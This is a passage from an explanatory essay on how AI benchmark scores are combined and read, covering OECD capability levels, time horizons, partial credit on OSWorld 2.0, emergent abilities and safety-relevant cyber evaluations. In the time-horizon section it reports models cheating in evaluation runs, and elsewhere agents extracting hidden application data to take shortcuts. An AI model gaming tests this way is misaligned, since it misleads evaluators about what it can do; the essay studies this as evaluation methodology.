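Opus scored slightly higher on documents and slides, but GPT-5.5 leads under every rule because Opus did so badly on spreadsheets. The lead grows from 5 points to 16 as the rule gets stricter. Spreadsheets make up 41% of the benchmark's tasks, and Opus would lead on the overall average only if they made up less than about 12%. For someone who only needs slides, the slides column is more useful than the combined scores.

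### The OECD's expert-rated levels

Percentages at least have a common unit. Combining scores is harder when each domain has its own expert-rated scale, as in the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. The November 2024 ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

| Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|
| Social interaction | Language |
| Problem solving | Creativity |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Knowledge, learning and memory |
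| Manipulation | Vision |
| Robotic intelligence | |

Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the OECD's scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. For each domain, the experts look for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD states that a system must have "most aspects" of a level. In its guidance on the method, however, it states that AI at a level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some.

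That difference can change a rating. The experts placed large language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language, because the models met most of the level 3 description but reasoned poorly and made things up. The experts chose level 3, but a stricter reading of "all" would have put the models at level 2.

The OECD ratings also describe the best system in each domain, which differs from one domain to another. Creativity is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models are typically at level 2 on creativity. AlphaZero can't write, so neither kind of system reaches level 3 in both language and creativity, but the ratings make a job that needs both seem within reach of AI. The OECD acknowledges that narrow abilities may not be easy to integrate into one general system.

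Equal numbers on different scales may not mean equal progress. The OECD places the end of hallucination (making up false information) at level 5 on its knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3 on its metacognition scale. It says it may need to harmonise these levels. It also built the scales so that past achievements fill the lower levels and unsolved problems the upper ones, which is partly why every domain was rated 2 or 3.

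The ratings are almost two years old. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presents a new measure of occupations and no revised ratings. The problem-solving rating is probably the most out of date, because the experts had considered only an early preview of the "reasoning" models when they kept it at level 2.

### Adding up gaps between levels

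The new measure, which the OECD published in May 2026, is the AI Capability Gap Index. It compares the level that an occupation requires in each of the nine domains with the level that AI has reached. A lower index means that AI is closer to what the job requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026) report these values:

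| Occupation group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sport and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

These values are too large to be average gaps per domain. On the November 2024 ratings, a job that required level 5 everywhere would be three levels short in five domains and two levels short in four. That is 23 levels in total, or 2.6 per domain. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls the figure a "total gap index", so it is probably a sum of this kind:

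gap = max(0, r₁ − a₁) + max(0, r₂ − a₂) + … + max(0, r₉ − a₉),

where r is the level the job requires and a is the level AI has reached. The max(0, …) prevents a surplus in one domain from cancelling a shortfall in another. Without it, AI's strength in vision could hide its weakness in social interaction.

Even with this protection, very different occupations can have the same total. Here are two invented ones:

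| | Shortfalls today | Total gap | Largest gap | Total after AI gains one level in every cognitive domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation P | Language 1, metacognition 1, knowledge 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Occupation Q | Manipulation 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A modest advance in language models would close P's gap and leave Q's unchanged. This matters for forecasts because a one-level advance in cognitive abilities would extend exposure to computer and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management, according to InvestmentNews.

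Either P or Q could be the more exposed occupation today. AI already meets Q's requirements in eight of nine domains, so a person might keep the manual work and hand the rest to AI. For P, AI needs only small improvements, but in three domains. Publishing the number of domains with a gap and the size of the largest gap alongside the total would distinguish the two cases.

Adding levels also treats them as equally spaced, although the OECD describes the differences between them as qualitative. The difference between health professionals (5.7) and education (5.8) therefore means very little. The difference between office work (0.8) and social services (6.4) is much more reliable because it would probably remain under any plausible spacing of the levels.

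Required levels are also uncertain. In 2025, the OECD planned to survey job experts about a sample of occupations and use statistical and AI-based methods to extend their answers to about 900 occupations. As a tentative example, it rated one teaching task, adapting lessons to students' needs, at level 5 for both language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. Measured against the November 2024 ratings, that task has a gap of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, more than the 5.8 for education as a whole. The difference may arise because other education jobs require less or because the final judgements were more lenient.

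The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses. Converting it into a number of workers also requires deciding which gaps are small enough to count. Il Foglio applied the method to office occupations in Italy and estimated that about 1.8 million workers were theoretically exposed. Only 16.4% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025.

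### Counting work above a chosen level

An evaluator can summarise levels without adding or averaging them by choosing one level and reporting the share of work at or above it, just as one can report the proportion of runs that reach a given stage. Anthropic reports that the share of its own AI research and development at or above a stated level of automation rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

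This measure needs only the order of the levels, but the choice of level still matters. On the original task, Model A is ahead of Model B at stage 4 and behind it at stage 5. The share can also jump when many pieces of work move from just below the chosen level to just above it. Publishing the share at every level would show whether that has happened.

A share also depends on what counts as one piece of work. A large project may be recorded as one entry or fifty, so a company could raise its share by splitting automated work into smaller entries. Weighting entries by hours would help, as it does with the stages of a task.

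Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the rater in August gave higher ratings than the rater in February would have given the same work, the scores would increase even if nothing else had changed. To rule this out, the same rater should score samples from both months, with people checking some of the ratings. An error of a few points wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a systematic tendency to overrate automation could affect both the level and the trend.

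### Estimating difficulty from the results

Another problem arises when models have taken different tests. A score of 50% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 73% on an easy one, and an average can't allow for this. *Item response theory*, the family of exam methods that includes the Rasch models, estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. A common version is

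P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where P is the chance that a model with ability θ (theta) passes an item of difficulty b, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats whole benchmarks as the items and puts models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks.

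Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the hard one has a difficulty of 2, and a is 1 for both. The model that scored 73% on the easy benchmark then has an ability of 1, and the model that scored 50% on the hard one has an ability of 2. The formula predicts that the second model would score 88% on the easy benchmark and the first would score 27% on the hard one.

Combining scores from different benchmarks requires an estimate of how difficult each benchmark is. If other models have been tested on both benchmarks, their results show how much harder one is than the other. If no model has been tested on both, and no chain of shared benchmarks connects them, the data can't show whether low scores come from a hard benchmark or weak models. A benchmark on which every model scores near 0% or 100% also adds little to the estimate.

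The resulting scale looks like an interval scale because of the assumed curve. Under that curve, a gain of one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given item by the same factor, wherever the model starts. An analyst could stretch the ability scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and predict exactly the same results. The data therefore support the order of the models and the predictions much better than they support a claim that one model improved "twice as much" as another.

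Using a single ability per model also lets strength in one domain fully compensate for weakness in another. Like a Rasch model, this formula would put GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 on all three types of KNOWS task, even though Opus did slightly better on two of them. Using several abilities per model could represent this difference, but the evaluator would again have several numbers to combine.

### Human time as a common scale

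Time horizons avoid estimating difficulty by measuring it in human working time. The evaluator finds out how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it falls to 80%. A common form of the curve is

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = β (log₂ h − log₂ t),

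where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with human time in place of the estimated difficulty.

If β is 0.69, every doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours then behaves like this:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
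|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.5 | 33% |

The model's 80% horizon is 1 hour. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve would have a shorter 80% horizon, so models can rank differently at the two thresholds.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks like those in AISI's suite of short, self-contained security problems. The institute timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It leaves out its simulated networks because it has only two, so the 32-step attack doesn't contribute to these time horizons.

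Horizons are mostly useful for tracking trends. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed the February figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on one unusual result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

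AISI also fitted a trend to METR's horizons for software tasks at the same 80% threshold. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The agreement between the two organisations' results is reassuring because they use different tasks, but it doesn't confirm that each doubling is an equal gain in capability, since both scales measure human effort.

### When models outgrow the tasks

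A time horizon is hard to estimate once a model succeeds on the longest tasks available. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To find an 80% horizon, the evaluator needs to see success fall to about 80%. Otherwise, the estimate depends on where the assumed curve would drop.

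The bands on AISI's chart, which come from the hierarchical bootstrap, extend very far upwards for the two newest models because of this problem. For GPT-5.5, about 37% of resamples omit the one long task it sometimes failed, because the procedure draws as many tasks as the suite contains, with replacement. In those resamples the model has a perfect record on long tasks, so the fitted horizon can be enormous. The wide band correctly indicates high uncertainty, but its upper end depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the model's ability.

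AISI's token limit helps keep the horizons measurable, because without it success rates are too high for the institute to calculate them. Longer tasks would be a better solution, but they require experts to spend days on each one.

Scoring rules can matter even more than the length of the tasks. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to roughly a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of about four months.

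To see how such a spread can arise, suppose a model attempts an 8-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, cheating in four and failing in two. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the model's horizon is 8 hours times its odds of success on that task.

| Runs with cheating count as | Success rate | Odds | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 5.3 hours |
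| Excluded | 4 of 6 | 2 | 16 hours |
| Successes | 8 of 10 | 4 | 32 hours |

With a flatter curve, the same ten runs would produce a much wider spread.

Counting cheating as failure suits a user who wants to know how often the model will complete tasks without cheating. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the runs where the model cheated assumes that they would otherwise have gone about as well as the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes is the hardest option to defend as a measure of ability, though an evaluator might want it as an upper bound.

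## What a milestone score says about capability

Readers use a published score to judge what a model can do. From an average, they often conclude that the model can nearly do the task, that progress is smooth or sudden, that a low-scoring model lacks the ability, or that the score measures what the benchmark's name suggests. Any of these conclusions can be wrong even if the evaluator made no mistakes.

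### Partial credit and finished work

Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have roughly 27 checkpoints each, with different weights. Programs check most of them against the computer's final state. A language model grades what the programs can't check, such as whether an email suits its context, and these grades make up 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed each task before it entered the benchmark. The designers also looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work, and for correct solutions that the graders would reject.

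Claude Opus 4.8 earned a partial score of 54.8% in June 2026. It completed 20.6% of tasks, which contributed 20.6 points. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it did not finish, on which it averaged 43%. Individual results vary a lot around such an average. In the runs that the designers studied in detail, Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing on 31% of tasks.

Agents could operate the applications and write code, but the checkpoints they missed tended to involve keeping track of constraints, noticing messages that arrived during a task, and checking work before submitting it. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It can read the rules, match the bank charges and submit the claim, but if it fills in one field wrongly or omits a document, an employer would have to send the claim back.

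A larger step budget can raise a model's partial score without helping it complete many more tasks. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, raising Opus 4.7's limit from 150 to 300 steps improved both measures. Raising it from 300 to 500 increased the partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but the model completed only one more task. Completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes.

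On other benchmarks, unfinished work can be much closer to done. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on the Legal Agent Benchmark, whose tasks are assignments a law firm might give a junior lawyer. Experts wrote a median of 56 criteria for each task. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria and fully passed 19.1% of the tasks, so it still met about 89% of the criteria on the average failed task. A failed task with 56 criteria would therefore have about six unmet. A senior lawyer might be able to fix all six in an hour, but even one might be serious enough to ruin a contract.

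Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 each completed about a fifth of the tasks on their respective benchmarks, but they made very different amounts of progress on the tasks they didn't finish. Readers can calculate the average milestone score for unfinished tasks if an evaluator publishes both the completion rate and the average milestone score for all tasks.

### Why 72.6% and 20.6% aren't comparable

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows, in a table row and a footnote, that this figure and the 20.6% from June measure different things. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that computer use went from mostly failing to mostly working in one summer.

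| | Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tasks completed in full | Partial credit |
| Tasks | All 108 | A subset that works without internet access |
| Release of the tasks | June 2026 | August 2026 |

The measure probably explains most of the gap, since Opus 4.8's partial score in June was already 54.8%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a completion rate for Astra. On the benchmark's leaderboard, configurations with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed 31% to 39% of their tasks. Astra's completion rate may be higher or lower than theirs, but a rate near 72.6% would be surprising.

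Partial scores from different publications can't be safely compared either. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% in OpenAI's table, 75.4% in Anthropic's system card and 77.7% in its best leaderboard entry. Anthropic used the August tasks with extra fixes to the setup and grading, and warns against comparing its results with those from earlier releases. OpenAI used the official settings without those fixes.

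Completion rate and partial score can also rank configurations differently. In one pair of leaderboard entries, Opus 5 completed 36.9% of tasks at "high" reasoning effort and 33.3% at the next level up, but its partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%. The difference in completion is about four tasks, so it may be due to chance.

### Smooth averages and sudden completions

A simple model shows how one improvement can look either gradual or abrupt. Suppose a task has 32 steps, an agent passes each step with the same probability p, and a run ends at its first failure. The chance of passing at least k steps is then pᵏ. The mean number of steps is the sum of these chances,

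mean = p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p),

and the completion rate is p³².

| Chance of passing each step | Mean steps | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the chance of passing a step rises by only eight percentage points, but the mean nearly triples and the completion rate rises about fifteenfold. A plot of completions alone would show almost no change up to p = 0.90, then a rapid rise.

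The same table shows why a mean of 23.3 out of 32 is hard to interpret. Under this model, an agent with that mean finishes about half of its runs, although it passes 73% of the steps on average. An agent with a mean of 8.7 passes 27% of the steps on average and finishes about one run in thirty.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect since 2022, mostly in relation to language model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On the tasks the paper collected, performance stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose steeply.

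*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. If a correct answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of about pᴸ, the same formula as the completion rate above. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. When the researchers rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic this way, the improvement looked smooth. Larger test sets also helped show gradual improvement, because they revealed that small models that had appeared to score zero were occasionally right.

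They also made abilities appear emergent on purpose. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, nobody had claimed that large vision models had emergent abilities, but one seemed to have them when it was scored with a harsh metric.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responds to the claim that emergence is a mirage, partly by arguing that a smoother metric isn't automatically better, since for many questions only the exact answer is useful. His point about usefulness is fair, and it is compatible with the arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues. Someone who needs all 32 steps sees a sudden change when the completion rate goes from 3% to 52%, even if every step improved gradually. The smooth curve also gives little reassurance about a dangerous task, because harm may depend on completion.

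Evidence that smooth metrics can jump too is a more serious challenge to the mirage argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested versions of models saved during training on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score (the squared gap between predicted probabilities and the truth). All three started to improve only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a threshold, so all-or-nothing marking can't be the whole cause. The exam format could be part of it, because a model that hasn't learned to answer by picking an option will score near chance on all three measures, however much it knows.

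Loss doesn't always predict abilities reliably. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case where two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do on data unlike their training data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These jumps support the view that some sudden changes are real, but the measures are very different from an agent's chance of finishing a long task.

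*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, while *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned. This intermediate view fits the evidence best. For a task with milestones, evaluators can investigate whether a jump is real by comparing successive models' chances of passing each stage. If the chances rise a little at every stage, the jump in completions comes from multiplying them. If one stage goes from nearly impossible to easy, the jump reflects a more specific change in the model.

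### Real steps are not equally hard

The constant-probability model's predictions can be tested against published results. The table below gives the value of p for each system that reproduces that system's average on AISI's 32-step network attack.

| | Mean steps | Fitted p | Completion rate, predicted and observed | Mean steps in unfinished runs, predicted and observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22%, 0 of 10 | 11.6, 16 |
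| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 25%, 1 of 10 | 11.9, 15.3 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 0.976 | 46%, 3 of 10 | 13.5, 17.7 |

Ten runs are too few to reject the model for any one system. But all three systems finished less often than predicted, and their unfinished runs got further than predicted. We would expect this if the early steps are easy and the main obstacles come later.

A single hard step could explain the Mythos Preview result. Suppose a model always passes every step except step 19, which it passes 30% of the time. It then completes 30% of its runs, stops after 18 steps in the rest, and averages 22.2 steps. To improve this model, a developer should work on step 19, whereas under the constant-probability model they should make every step more reliable. The real task probably has several hard steps, and we can't identify them from the average and completion rate.

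The OSWorld 2.0 results depart from the model even more clearly. If the agent passed every checkpoint on every task independently and with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 94% for it to complete 20.6% of tasks with 27 checkpoints each. The partial score would then also be about 94%, but it was 54.8%. Some tasks must therefore be much easier for the agent than others, or a single mistake must make it miss many checkpoints at once.

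Evaluators can't easily predict which parts of a task an agent will find hard. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the time a person needs for each task with the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. One task has a pop-up window that keeps moving. A person can close it easily, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

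Real agents also usually retry after an error, so p is the chance of getting past a step before the budget runs out. Time spent on one step leaves less for the next, and a bad plan can hurt every later step in the same run. The constant-probability model helps show how small changes multiply, but it is a poor way to predict a real system's completion rate from its average.

### Rare successes

A model with a low average score may still be able to complete the task. Suppose one model stops after step 10 in 99 of 100 runs and finishes all 32 steps in the other, while a second model stops after step 10 in every run. Their means are 10.22 and 10. No reader would notice the difference, though only the first model has ever completed the task.

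Small tests usually miss such a success altogether. If each run has a 1% chance of finishing, the chance of seeing at least one finish in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Runs | Chance of at least one finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a model completed the attack in 1% of runs, about nine in ten evaluators who made ten runs each would report a completion rate of zero. A determined user could keep trying. At $85 per run, AISI's estimate for Opus 4.6 on the network attack, each success would cost an average of $8,500, which many criminal groups could afford.

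Repeated attempts help less when the failures have a common cause. In OpenAI's results for SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four. It evidently had little or no chance on many of the tasks it failed. The formula for rare success therefore applies only to repeated runs of one task, and only if the chance of success is the same for every run.

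Rare successes are also easy to confuse with grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, a model that never succeeds will appear to succeed 1% of the time. A person should therefore read the log of any run that seems to show a dangerous ability for the first time.

### Choosing a number for a safety decision

The best run matters most when a single success would do serious harm and failed attempts have few consequences. Someone trying to break into a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without anyone knowing. For that threat, one verified success in a hundred runs matters more than the average of the other 99. An evaluator who reports the best run also has to report the number of runs.

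A failed attack on a live system may alert the defenders, so an attacker may get only one or two tries. For such an attacker, the completion rate matters. Evaluators should measure it with a large token budget, since a serious attacker won't stop at a limit chosen for convenience. A limit of 10 million tokens would have missed every completion of the 32-step attack.

Harm sometimes begins before the end of the task. If an intruder can steal customer records at stage 4 of 6, the right figure is the proportion of runs that reach stage 4. On that measure, Model A is slightly more dangerous than Model B (4 runs in 10 against 3), although only B finishes the task. The average stage alone is rarely the best basis for judging this danger, because it combines runs that reached the harmful stage with runs that stopped before it.

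When people rely on a system to get things right, they need to know how consistent it is. The Toolathlon benchmark has 108 office and data tasks, and Anthropic ran each three times per model:

| | Average success rate | At least one of three succeeded | All three succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |

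Opus 4.8 solved about seven more tasks than Fable 5.1 at least once, but Fable solved two more on every attempt. The middle column is more useful to an evaluator asking what a model might be able to do, and the last column to a company about to hand its bookkeeping over to a model.

### Whether the score measures the named capability

A precise score may still measure something other than its label suggests. In psychology, a test has *construct validity* if its results reflect the ability or trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), applies this idea to AI. Users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, but a model that scores high on one set of mathematics questions may have seen the answers in training, or may fail when someone changes the names in a problem.

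Kearns suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks can give a better estimate than any one of them, because their errors partly average out. This works for errors that differ between benchmarks. If all the benchmarks reward the same irrelevant quality, adding more will make the estimate more precise but no more valid.

Similarly, when researchers applied statistical methods from intelligence testing to language models, the main ability they extracted was largely a stand-in for each model's parameter count. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size, capability and measurement error. On public leaderboard data, it fitted better than the methods from intelligence testing and predicted scores on benchmarks it hadn't used more accurately than a rival approach. The data come from tests with short questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long agent tasks.

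A good first check on a milestone score is whether the runs exercised the capability at all. *OSWorld 2.0* tagged each task with the difficulties it contains, such as following a tutorial or dealing with conflicting information, then labelled runs by three models as "handled", "blocked" or "untested" for each difficulty. A run that fails before the tutorial matters, or takes a shortcut past it, is untested on following tutorials and is not evidence about that capability.

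Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface on about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data on about 14%. A harmless shortcut is a legitimate success if the capability being measured is getting office work done, but it shows very little about whether a model can operate a graphical interface as a person would.

Two tests of "computer use" can also share a name and give very different results. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which has short tasks, and completed 20.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

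AISI's network attack raises the same problem in a domain where the label matters more. According to AISI, the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A model that finishes all 32 steps can attack a network like that without help, but this doesn't show whether it could get into a well-defended company. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

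### Ceilings and test conditions

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't show how much further Astra could go or whether its successor is better. A high score can also depend on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on the same puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

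Other easily overlooked conditions also lower scores. AISI names the simple agent software it uses for its shorter cyber tasks as one such condition, along with its token limit. Safeguards can also greatly lower scores. In Anthropic's run of OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 got zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, even if it could have done the task.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on the treatment of refusals. When Fable 5.1 refused part of a task, an older Claude model took over, which happened on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The combined system solved 60 tasks (22.9%). Counting every assisted task as a failure cut the score to 28 tasks (10.7%), but those 28 were 42% of the 67 tasks that Fable handled alone. None of these percentages is a clean measure of Fable's ability, because the tasks that trigger refusals may be harder or easier than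 the rest.

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on the threat. Scores from tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer can get from the product. They are weak evidence of what a thief could do with a copy of the model, or what a user could do after bypassing the safeguards. OpenAI therefore ran its exploit tests on Astra without production safeguards.

Published scores can also be too high. OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score across effort levels. Because these scores are noisy, the highest will tend to be above what the model would score if retested at the same effort level.

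### What averages are good for

An evaluator can use average scores to detect improvement before a system ever completes a run. In the constant-probability model, suppose a new version of an agent raises p from 0.80 to 0.90, and the evaluator runs each version 30 times. The means differ by 4.7 steps, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the evaluator would probably notice the improvement. But the new version would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing none of its 30 runs.

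That warning could be valuable for a dangerous task, because completions would soon follow. At p = 0.90 the agent finishes 3% of runs, and at p = 0.95 it finishes 19%. The real network attack followed a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 got halfway on average before Mythos Preview finished any runs.

Averages don't always give warning, though. If a model always stops at the same hard step, its average will stay flat until the model starts passing that step, and then the average and the completion rate may jump together. The average works best as a warning when the remaining difficulty is spread over many steps.

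Average partial scores are also more sensitive than completion rates when completion is rare. On the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.3% of tasks at medium effort and 8.3% at maximum effort, a difference of one task. Its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped it get further. The DeepRed security puzzles and the laboratory trial with novices also had too few completions to be informative, so most of the evidence came from the intermediate steps.

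Individual milestones are more useful for diagnosis than their average, but partial scores for different kinds of task can still help locate a problem. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need visual precision, 51.2% to 43.9%. Opus scored higher on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user a question, 52.0% to 43.1%. Only six tasks are of the second kind, so at a completion rate of about 15%, each model would finish about one of them on average. Partial scores at least give a developer somewhere to start looking, and the developer can then check the run logs to see whether an agent failed to ask, asked the wrong question or ignored the answer.
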